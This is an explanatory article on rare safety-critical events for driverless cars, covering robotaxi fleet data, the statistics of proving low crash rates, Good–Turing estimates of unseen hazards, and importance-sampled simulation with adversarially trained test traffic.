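# Rare Safety-Critical Events in Autonomous Driving: Simulation, World Models and Fleet-Scale Risk

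## Driverless cars and rare dangerous events

A driverless car drives on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Several companies now run fleets of them as taxis, mainly in American and Chinese cities. Each car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving, with no human expected to take over.

Nearly everything an ADS meets on the road is routine, and even human drivers seldom crash badly. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers. It estimates that people driving on similar streets in its cities have 0.21 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone, or one in nearly five million miles. Developers therefore have few recordings of dangerous events for training and testing their software. The shortage gets worse as the cars improve, because safer cars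 produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) calls this problem the "curse of rarity".

### How an automated driving system works

A typical robotaxi carries cameras, radar and lidar, a device that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Perception software combines the sensor readings to identify nearby objects, such as cars, cyclists and kerbs, and to work out where each one is and how fast it is moving. Prediction software then forecasts where each moving road user will go over the next few seconds. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the car's path and speed, and a controller turns that choice into steering and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second.

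Errors pass down this chain, but many do no harm. If the perception software labels a pedestrian as a signpost in one camera frame, it will usually correct the label in the next. Liu and Feng point out that the danger lies in a run of such errors over successive frames. Runs are much less likely than single errors, which makes them much harder to find in recorded data.

Another weakness of a strict sequence of stages is that the prediction software finishes its forecast before the planner starts, so the forecast for a neighbouring car cannot depend on what the driverless car is about to do. When two cars merge into one lane, the other driver's behaviour does depend on that. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a survey of learned driving models, give this as a reason for combining the stages. In an end-to-end system, developers train the whole chain together,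 from sensor readings to planned path. One design in the survey, GenAD, represents the driverless car and everyone around it in a shared latent space, a compressed numerical description that the network learns, and generates all their possible futures together. Another, DriveLaW, passes the internal representation of a video-generating model straight to the planner, so the forecast and the plan are based on the same representation.

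Merging leaves engineers with fewer intermediate results to inspect when they want to know why a car did something odd. Zeng and Dong also note that learned driving systems have proved brittle when conditions differed from their training data.

### Driverless service and driver assistance

Many private cars can steer and keep their distance by themselves while the person in the driver's seat watches the road and stands ready to intervene. This is supervised driver assistance, or Level 2 on the scale set by SAE International, an engineering society whose terms most of the industry uses. At Level 3, the car drives but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the car drives within stated conditions and no one needs to take over. Robotaxis without a driver operate at Level 4.

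The distinction matters for safety records. A supervised car may avoid a crash because its driver brakes, so its record reflects the performance of both the driver and the system. Mixing the categories also distorts any sense of scale. The Chinese company WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a notice of quarterly results for the Hong Kong stock exchange, reports about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles and more than 100,000 deliveries of a system for private cars that the company classes between Level 2 and Level 3.

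Operators of driverless cars employ remote staff who give the cars guidance but do not steer them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 at which Waymo's remote team helped a car, based on filings with the state's regulator. That is 4.9 per thousand miles, or roughly one every 200 miles. Most of these stops presumably involved no danger, but they show how often cars on the road today encounter situations that their software does not resolve alone.

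Every driverless service also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer has approved its ADS to drive. Regulators can narrow this domain. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. A ban on a class of road is easy to program, but conditions that change during a trip, such as rain flooding a street, are harder to handle. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, mentions a recall of more than 3,000 Waymo cars over a software problem that led some of them to drive into standing water.

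### Dangerous events and how developers test for them

A safety-critical event is a crash, or a situation that would become one without prompt and correct action. An event that ends without contact is a near miss. A cyclist who swerves in front of a car creates a safety-critical event whether or not the car stops in time.

Engineers often say that the remaining danger lies in the "long tail", meaning the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of that danger. Liu and Feng complain that people in the field use the phrase loosely and without a formal definition. They argue that the problem is hard because dangerous situations are rare and each depends on a great many variables at once, including the weather, the road layout and the habits of the people on the road, whether or not the distribution is long-tailed. The phrase is still a handy label for the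 variety of things that can go wrong, but it does not by itself explain why software fails to learn them.

Because these events occur so rarely on the road, developers use two kinds of test on recorded or simulated traffic. In open-loop testing, engineers feed the planner a recorded drive and compare the path it proposes with the path the human driver took. The planner's proposals do not change the recording. In closed-loop simulation, the simulator moves the car as the planner chose, lets the other road users react, and builds the next moment from the result.

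Suppose a planner drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb at every step. It scores well in an open-loop test, because the recording puts the car back in the middle of the lane at each step. In a closed-loop test, where the drift accumulates, the car ends up on the pavement. Zeng and Dong warn that neither better open-loop accuracy nor more realistic-looking video necessarily makes closed-loop driving safer. Their warning is about world models in particular, which are learned models that predict how a scene will develop from its present state and the actions taken in it. Closed-loop results, however, are only as good as the simulated road users. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, the tested car will look safer than it is.

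### Three meanings of "rare"

Writers on driverless cars use the word "rare" for at least three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the situation is common and only the bad outcome is rare. City drivers encounter jaywalkers every day, nearly always without harm, so developers have many recordings of jaywalkers but very few of collisions with them. A small error in the predicted path can make the difference. According to Liu and Feng, such an error causes either a false alarm, which makes the car drive too timidly, or a missed alarm, which leads to an accident. More footage of ordinary encounters helps a little, but near misses help more because they are close to the boundary between harmless encounters and collisions, which the software has to get right.

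Other situations, such as freeway closures for roadworks, are well known, but a given car seldom meets them. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, even though the company already knew about the hazard. According to Potter, it had paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, and in June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen earlier incursions. Because such situations are known, engineers can recreate them on a test track or in a simulator as often as they like.

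Other situations are of a kind that nobody has foreseen, so no one can give a current example. Liu and Feng mention a close case, the misidentification of an unknown object. The object might be a piece of machinery that has fallen off a lorry and resembles nothing in the training data. Engineers can anticipate that strange objects will turn up and design the software to avoid anything solid, but they cannot list the objects or predict which ones the software will mistake for a shadow. Tests written from a list will therefore miss such cases. Finding them takes either a great deal of driving or a method of generating situations that no engineer wrote down.

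### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The car industry has built a related distinction into one of its safety standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It applies, for example, when a lidar works perfectly but the software mistakes spray from a wet road for a wall. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers failures of the lidar itself. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they know of the scenario and whether the car's behaviour in it could lead to harm.

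| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Following a lane in light traffic | A closed work zone that the car may enter |
| **Unknown** | A strange object that the car would steer around | A strange object that the software would take for a shadow |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazard, engineers can change the software or narrow the operational design domain so that the car never meets the scenario, then test whether the change worked. They have to search for unknown hazards through long road trials, randomised simulation and analysis of what the sensors and software do badly. Once found, a hazard moves into the known area but remains hazardous until somebody fixes it. A developer who searches well will therefore see the list of known faults grow for a while, which outsiders can easily mistake for the car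 getting worse.

Nobody can count the scenarios in the unknown area, so developers can argue only indirectly that it is small, for instance from how rarely surprises occur as they drive more miles. The standard also sets no figure for acceptable risk, so developers have to choose and defend their own. A common situation with a rare bad outcome is also hard to place in the table. A pedestrian crossing mid-block, for example, is harmless at one distance and deadly at another, so engineers have to divide the scenario by speed, distance and line of sight before they can label each case harmless or hazardous.

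### Fleets in late 2026

How soon an unknown hazard appears depends partly on exposure, the number of miles driven over which analysts count events. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Ramirez, 2026), a Reuters article from 19 October, says that, according to unnamed sources cited by the news site Semafor, Waymo has 4,000 cars and aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The Los Angeles Times counts more than 1,000 Waymo cars operating in Los Angeles alone. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox compete with Waymo on a smaller scale.

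Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, an increase of about 3.9 million a week. Waymo puts the pace at over 4 million. California accounts for much of that. Hubbard reports 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter, or about 2.5 million a week, up 18% from the previous quarter. The cars had no passengers for nearly half of those miles, but the empty miles still count in safety statistics because an empty car can also hit a pedestrian.

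Among Chinese operators, Baidu reports in *Baidu Announces Third Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) that its Apollo Go service drove about 34 million "autonomous kilometers" in the quarter, or roughly 1.6 million miles a week. Baidu does not separate out the kilometres driven with nobody at the wheel, so the figure is not strictly comparable with Waymo's. Pony AI reports 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year in its Hong Kong exchange notice, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide has 4,100 Level 4 vehicles. More than 2,300 are robotaxis, about 600 of them in the Middle East, and the rest include buses and street sweepers.

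### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study how driverless cars handle rare dangerous events in several ways. Mathematical theory can establish how much data a developer needs before a model can learn a rare event, or before a claim of a low crash rate is credible. Simulation can produce many dangerous events, but they may differ from real ones. In controlled experiments, researchers change one thing, such as the training data or the planner, and measure how the car's driving changes. Fleet statistics cover real injuries on real roads, but they require millions of miles of driving and a fair comparison with human drivers. Case reports, such as recall filings and regulators' orders, describe single failures in enough detail to trace their causes, but calculating a failure rate also requires the fleet's total mileage.

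## Statistical theory: learning from and counting rare events

A fleet that has driven ten million miles without killing anyone may be very safe or just lucky. A fleet that kills someone every twenty million miles on average would still have about a 61% chance of driving ten million miles without a death. Developers and regulators therefore need to know which death rates a clean record rules out.

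### How much a clean record proves

Let λ be the car's true number of deaths per mile and n the miles driven. If deaths occur independently of each other and at a constant rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The chance of seeing none is then e^(−λn). To find the 95% upper limit, an analyst looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

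e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, ten million miles without a death rule out, with 95% confidence, death rates above about three per ten million miles, which is still some 27 times the American average. The confidence level is a property of the procedure. A car whose true rate was above the limit would complete those miles without a death at most one time in twenty, but this does not mean that this particular car has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

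*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. It started from the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

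A record with no events gives only an upper bound on the event rate. To estimate the rate itself, analysts need to observe events, and the relative error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number observed. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to cause 96 deaths before analysts could estimate its death rate to within 20% of the true figure. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

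Proving an improvement is harder still, because the test has to detect the gap between two rates. If the cars really are 20% safer than people, 5 billion miles give an even chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence, and 11 billion give an 80% chance. The distance grows with the inverse square of the gap, so for cars that are only 5% safer it rises to 215 billion miles. More frequent events need much less driving:

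| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a rate above the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

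When the report came out, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 3.9 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles take about 16 months and 11 billion take 54 years. Waymo can therefore drive enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about injuries and ordinary crashes, but not yet about modest improvements in the death rate.

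Even these distances are minimums, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as a known constant. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and official counts miss many minor crashes. Their basic point also predates driverless cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the report does not mention two aerospace papers, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, that preceded it by almost 25 years.

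### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Scarcity also slows the training of the software. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step they compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would most improve the result. They cannot compute the gradient over all possible driving, so they estimate it by averaging over a batch of samples, which introduces some random error.

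Liu and Feng base their "curse of rarity" on how sampling error behaves when only a small share p of the samples carries useful information. In the simplest case, ordinary samples contribute nothing and every dangerous one contributes the same amount, g. The average over n samples then has mean pg and variance p(1−p)g²/n, so its relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the mean) is about 1/(np). Each tenfold drop in p therefore requires ten times as many samples to keep the same relative variance.

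If one sample in a million is dangerous, 99.9% of 1,000-sample batches contain no dangerous samples. A developer needs about 100 million samples to estimate the gradient with a typical error of 10%.

Real training data make the problem worse because ordinary samples also move the parameters. These movements may cancel over the long run, but they add noise within a batch. Liu and Feng's theorem compares two ways of averaging the same batch: one uses every sample, and the other sets the contributions of ordinary samples to zero. Both are correct on average, but using every sample gives at least 1/p times the variance, where p is the proportion of samples that are dangerous. If one sample in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large.

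The proof assumes that the contributions of ordinary samples cancel out exactly and that the mean square of a sample's contribution does not depend on whether the sample is dangerous. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are random, and they treat both assumptions as conveniences for the proof. Treating them this way seems fair for a network trained only to avoid collisions. But ordinary driving does carry information for a network that must also learn to keep its lane, so the theorem fits that case less well.

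Liu and Feng also write that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity. They define rarity as the number of powers of ten in 1/p, so this means growth only in proportion to 1/p. It can happen even if the noise from ordinary samples stays the same, because the useful signal shrinks as dangerous samples become scarcer. In a 2022 draft, Liu and Feng describe this as a falling signal-to-noise ratio.

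Discarding the ordinary samples is harder than it looks, because someone has to decide which ones are ordinary. The draft points out that crashes alone are not enough, because a network trained to lower its crash rate also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing, so that it learns from rewards as well as penalties. Much of a recording that ends in a crash may also be ordinary driving, from which the network learns nothing until another driver does something dangerous.

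### Effects on each part of the system

Liu and Feng estimate that in perception data, common examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. Standard methods for unbalanced data, such as giving extra weight to the scarce classes, usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. Prediction software must be most precise in dangerous encounters, for which it has the fewest recordings. The same shortage affects the models of human drivers that developers use in simulators.

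The noisy gradient directly impairs planners that learn by trial and error. Instead of using a learned planner, some engineers use formal methods to prove mathematically that a car cannot cause a crash as long as certain conditions hold, such as other cars never braking harder than some limit. Rarity also limits this approach, because engineers cannot check these conditions against dangerous situations they have hardly ever observed.

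The mileage problem also affects validation. One shortcut is importance sampling, in which a simulator produces dangerous events more often than they really occur and analysts weight the results down to correct for this. The estimates can become very noisy in complicated traffic. Liu and Feng report that many test methods are therefore limited to short scenes with few moving objects.

Complicated traffic is hard to test because it has so many variables. Testing every combination of ten values per variable takes 100 tests for two variables and ten billion for ten. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality, and in their draft Liu and Feng attribute the "long-tail" problem to its combination with the curse of rarity.

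Liu and Feng propose three approaches, which developers can combine:

- Train on more data from rare events. Developers can filter ordinary driving out of their recordings, generate dangerous scenes artificially, or run new software silently while a person drives and save the moments where the two disagree. Tesla has proposed this silent comparison, known as shadow mode, but Liu and Feng found no published details of how it works.
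- Build models that generalise and reason better, so that they need fewer examples. People learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and large language models show some ability to reason about unfamiliar scenes, although they also make things up. The human comparison flatters the idea a little, since a learner driver has already spent years watching how people and objects move.
- Make dangerous events less frequent. Formal rules can keep the car driving defensively, and roadside sensors can show it what its own sensors miss. The extra information takes time to gather and process, however, and Liu and Feng warn that it may make the car's decisions worse when there is little time to act.

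Only the approach based on better reasoning offers much help with a kind of event that appears nowhere in the data.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on driverless car safety, argues that rare events may account for most of the danger. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, he imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and offers two explanations for that rate.

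Suppose a vehicle encounters a surprise once every million miles on average. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, the developer has seen each kind about ten times and may have fixed them all. If there are instead 100,000 equally common kinds, each turns up once in 100 billion miles. A billion test miles still produce about a thousand surprises, but they cover only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

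The two cars have the same failure rate before testing but respond to the same test programme in opposite ways. The zero-event bound does not distinguish between them, because it depends only on the total number of events. Koopman concludes in the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if real surprises have a heavy tail, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough. Such a car would also have to detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them.

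Whether the tail of real traffic is that heavy is an empirical question, and Koopman poses it as one in the title of his slide on the subject. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a more recent essay by Koopman, explains why he thinks it is. Many unusual situations are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a stop sign on a fixed post with a pedestrian leaning on it means stop and then go, but one on a pole held by a road worker means stop and wait until the worker turns it round. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs all appear in any decent training set, but the number of ways to combine them with other ordinary things is practically endless. The world also keeps changing, so old data miss new combinations.

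### Estimating the share of events nobody has seen

Developers can apply the Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, to their own logs to estimate how heavy the tail is. They sort the logged events into kinds, count the kinds that occur exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of events. The result estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet in the log.

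Suppose a log contains 200 events, of which 40 are the only ones of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate is 40/200, so about 20% of future events should be of a kind that nobody has logged. This works because if we shuffle the log, the last event differs in kind from the other 199 only if it is one of those 40, which has a probability of 20%.

*Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator* gives a general formula that also covers kinds that have occurred before. If φ(k) is the number of kinds seen exactly k times among n events, those kinds have a combined estimated probability of (k+1)φ(k+1)/n. With k = 0, this is the number of one-off kinds divided by n. If 15 kinds in the example occurred exactly twice, the one-off kinds should account for 2 × 15/200, or 15%, of future events. They made up 20% of the log, which overstates their future share because some of them appeared by luck.

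The estimate is very different for Koopman's two cars. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost no kind appears exactly once in a billion-mile log, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the thousand logged events are the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. The estimate also shows how much fixing known faults can help. In the log of 200 events, perfect repairs of every kind seen so far would cut the event rate by about 80%, because the other 20% comes from kinds not yet seen. If that log covers 50 million miles, the repaired car would still meet a new kind of dangerous event about once every 1.25 million miles.

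These figures depend heavily on what counts as a kind. If an analyst decides that 20 of the 40 one-off events belong to kinds already in the log, the estimate halves to 10%. If the analyst describes every event down to the weather and the colour of the other car, each one is unique and the estimate becomes 100%. The method also does not estimate how severe the missing events will be.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it, a definition that suits engineers. Their main contribution is an upper limit on the probability of a new failure that stays valid whenever the developer stops testing. A developer who recalculates an ordinary confidence limit every week and stops on the first good result will stop too early too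 often, because one of many checks is likely to look good by chance. On logs from software that writes computer code, the new limit was tighter than an ordinary Good–Turing limit, even one with no allowance for repeated checks. They did not test it on cars.

They also prove a result relevant to Koopman's worry, that nobody can put a useful limit on the probability of unseen failures without looking at the data, because some distribution always has a tail heavy enough to keep that probability near 100%. So no fixed number of test miles can be enough for every possible car.

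Some kinds of event may also have occurred too rarely for the software to learn them. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to estimate the total probability of situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. In the log of 200 events, if the minimum were two examples per kind, the estimate would be 20% for unseen kinds plus 15% for kinds seen once, or 35%.

### Constant rates, independent miles and new software

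All the counting results assume a constant failure rate. They still hold approximately if the rate varies but the variation averages out, as it does between day and night when the mix of hours stays the same. They become unreliable when the mix of driving conditions changes. For example, a hundred million failure-free miles on city streets give no direct evidence about freeways, where the car has to react to different hazards at higher speeds.

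Miles must also be independent, which they are not when one cause affects many cars. A storm that floods several streets can catch ten cars within an hour. If failures always arrive in groups of ten, a clean record of n miles limits the rate of groups to 3/n per mile and the rate of failures to 30/n, ten times the limit for independent failures. Clustering also distorts the Good–Turing estimate. Ten failures of the same kind from one flood raise the total but not the number of kinds seen only once, so the log looks more complete than it is.

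The assumption operators break most often is that the car stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply in the same mailing-list discussion as Ladkin's, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience. The bound applies to the version that drove the miles. A new release may fix one fault and introduce another, and a retrained network can behave differently in situations where its developers never intended a change.

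If a developer with Waymo's weekly mileage issued a release every six weeks and counted only the current version's miles, each version would accumulate about 23 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 13 per 100 million miles, or 12 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. Under this strict counting rule, no version would be in use long enough to demonstrate its safety, and releasing fixes more often would weaken the evidence further by leaving fewer miles per version.

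Starting again from zero is surely too harsh when a release changes one map label. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a reason to treat the rate as roughly constant through small updates. If a simple safety system without machine learning can always stop the car and prevents most accidents, the overall rate may hardly change when engineers retrain the software around it. They concede that retraining also changes which errors the safety system has to catch. For a major revision or a move to another country, they treat the rates before and after as two separate unknowns.

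### Using prior evidence

Bayesian statistics lets developers combine a car's road record with evidence from design reviews, simulations and tests of individual parts. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the road test, and updates it with the miles driven. The result is the probability that the failure rate is below some limit.

When the record contains few or no failures, the answer depends strongly on the prior, and a mathematically convenient choice can smuggle in optimism. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the true rate is no higher than an engineering target ε, and a floor below which no car's rate could plausibly lie. They then search all the priors that fit these statements and use the one that gives the most pessimistic result. They call the method conservative Bayesian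 inference. For a clean record, the miles needed to claim a rate below p with confidence c come to:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

If p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, c is 95%, and the target is a hundred times lower than p, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the target needs about 69 million miles without a death. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the conference paper that preceded the study, compares the same 69 million with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is 50% confident needs 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure, and one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence, so that confidence has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues would base it on verified safety systems and on how often similar systems with similar checks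 turned out to be sound, but that track record is still short for software that learns to drive.

The result is different when deaths occur. The conference paper considers a case with 43 deaths, about the number expected over RAND's 5 billion miles if the cars are 20% safer than people. The conservative method then requires 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods. A car that met the target would almost never cause so many deaths, so those deaths are strong evidence against the favourable prior belief.

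Bayesian methods can carry some evidence over to a new software release too, but the assessor has to justify a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. If that probability is 90%, this argument cannot support more than 90% confidence in the new version, no matter how many miles the old one drove. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, also describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. The operator starts with limited driving and claims only that the cars will probably complete the next stretch without a failure. Each failure-free stretch supports a claim about a longer one. This limits the harm while there is little evidence, although the public still bears some of the risk of testing whether the cars are safe.

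Salako and Muhammad's own results concern the quality of the logs. They consider a safety monitor that either lets the planner's choice go ahead or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, and a crude log may record only that it failed. They show that assessors who make cautious assumptions to allow for the missing detail can still be dangerously optimistic.

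### Using less severe events

Analysts can also count events that happen more often. The human benchmark Waymo uses for its own cities is 0.21 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles. Ruling out a worse rate takes about 14 million miles without such a crash. A large fleet can drive that far within a single six-week software release, which partly solves the problem of changing software.

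However, the milder an event is, the less closely it is related to death and serious injury. Developers have long reported disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software. Liu and Feng's draft uses them as a rough measure of safety, comparing 20 disengagements per million miles for the best driverless car in California's 2021 figures with 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers. Zhao and colleagues accept that the trend in disengagements helps developers plan their work but reject it as a basis for safety claims. A test driver may take over for many reasons, and a cautious driver will do so more often than a bold one in the same car.

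Minor crashes are better evidence than disengagements because they involve actual contact. But to infer a death rate from them, analysts have to assume that driverless cars have the same ratio of minor to fatal crashes as human drivers. That ratio could easily differ. For example, a software change that halved scrapes in car parks would make a fleet look much safer on this measure, even if its cars hit pedestrians at speed as often as before.

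## Simulated traffic that makes dangerous events frequent

Deadly crashes are too rare to count in road driving, but developers can make them more frequent in a simulator. If the simulated drivers around the tested car behave recklessly, a crash that would take millions of miles to occur in ordinary traffic happens within a few runs. The crash rate in such traffic is far too high, so analysts have to convert it back to the rate for ordinary traffic. Many methods skip this conversion and only collect failures, so engineers can find faults but can't tell how often those faults would cause harm.

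### Importance sampling

The usual way to make the conversion is importance sampling. The analyst needs a model of ordinary traffic that assigns a probability P(x) to every possible run x, where a run is the full sequence of what the other road users do. The method then has four steps:

1. The analyst chooses a riskier distribution, q(x), in which the other drivers cut in or brake hard more often.
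2. The simulator draws runs from q, and the tested car drives through each of them.
3. For each run that ends in a crash, the analyst calculates a weight, W = P(x)/q(x). This likelihood ratio compares how likely the run is in ordinary traffic with how likely it is in the risky traffic.
4. The analyst adds up the weights and divides by the total number of runs, including those without a crash.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one ordinary run in 1,000, and the analyst raises this to one in ten. Each crash that follows a cut-in then counts as a hundredth of a crash. If the run also contains a second, independent event that the analyst made a hundred times as common, the weights multiply and the crash counts as one ten-thousandth. On average, the weighted crash rate equals the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

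Sampling from q can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In n ordinary runs, the relative standard error for an event of probability p is √((1−p)/(np)). If p is one in a million, getting that error down to 10% takes about 100 million runs. Suppose the analyst finds a q under which the car crashes in 10% of runs and every crash has the same weight, which must be p/0.1, or one in 100,000. The only remaining uncertainty is in the share of runs that crash, so 0.1 replaces p in the formula. A 10% error then takes 900 runs, of which about 90 end in a crash.

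Unequal weights are hard to avoid in realistic traffic, because the simulator multiplies ratios for many vehicles over many moments. If 89 of those 90 crashes had a weight of one in 100,000 and the last had a weight of one in 1,000, that single run would supply more than half of the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues write in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that, in most methods, the variance grows exponentially with the number of variables. To limit the variance, they change only a few actions at a few moments, since a vehicle that behaves exactly as it would in ordinary traffic contributes a ratio of one and adds no variance.

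### Dangers the sampler never proposes

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if q can produce every crash that could happen in ordinary traffic. Suppose the true crash rate is one per million runs, with 60% of crashes due to cut-ins and 40% due to wrong-way drivers. If q never produces a wrong-way driver, the estimate settles at 0.6 per million.

The computed error does not reflect this, because the analyst calculates it from the spread of weights across the runs, none of which contains a wrong-way driver. More runs make the wrong estimate look more certain. Its computed error might fall from 10% after 900 runs to 1% after 90,000, while the true rate stays far outside both ranges.

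A q that produces the danger extremely rarely is almost as bad. If it generates the wrong-way crash once in ten million runs, a test of 900 runs has less than one chance in 10,000 of including it. Nearly every such test would yield an estimate of 0.6 per million with a small reported error. If a test did include the crash, the crash's weight would be 4, and the estimate would be more than 4,000 times too high. These errors average out over endless repetitions, but that doesn't help a developer who runs the test once.

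Analysts can guard against missed dangers by drawing some of the runs from ordinary traffic. But by the rule of three, if a thousand ordinary runs produce no surprise, they rule out only missed dangers that cause a crash in more than about three runs per thousand. Ruling out a missed danger of one in a million takes three million ordinary runs, and the method was supposed to avoid running that many. Analysts therefore have to rely on their own knowledge of traffic to decide which dangers q should include.

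### Dense reinforcement learning

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose q using reinforcement learning, which improves a network by trial and error according to a numerical reward. At each moment, a formula called the criticality measure approximates the chance of a crash over a short horizon, such as the next second. The method uses this estimate to select the most dangerous nearby vehicle and the manoeuvre that vehicle could use to cause a crash. The network then outputs only the probability that the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre. If the vehicle doesn't, it behaves like those in recorded traffic, as all the other vehicles do throughout.

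The reward is derived from the variance of the estimate. A run without a crash scores zero, and a run with a crash incurs a penalty equal to the product of two weights. One weight uses the q that the network is learning, and the other uses the fixed q that generates the training runs. The average penalty is the part of the variance that depends on the learned q, so the network can reduce the variance by making crashes more likely in the learned traffic, especially those that are relatively likely in ordinary traffic.

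When Feng and colleagues let the network generate its own training runs as it learned, instead of using the fixed q, crashes became more frequent during training. But the resulting test traffic underestimated the car's crash rate.

Training also runs into Liu and Feng's curse of rarity. "Dense" reinforcement learning counters it by deleting uninformative states from the training data, meaning those in which the criticality measure shows no significant danger. It then joins the remaining states, so the reward at the end of a run passes back only through the dangerous ones. It drops any run that has no dangerous state.

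Feng and colleagues first showed the effect on a simpler task, in which the network had to cause as many crashes as possible. It controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and chose among 33 actions for each of them every tenth of a second. The method discarded 80.5% of the runs and 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data never improved, while one trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes. In one attack, a vehicle cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and caused the crash. The method removed the 28 harmless time steps between the two manoeuvres from the training data, so the network could link the first manoeuvre to the second.

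They then measured how many tests the full method needs to estimate a crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
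| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

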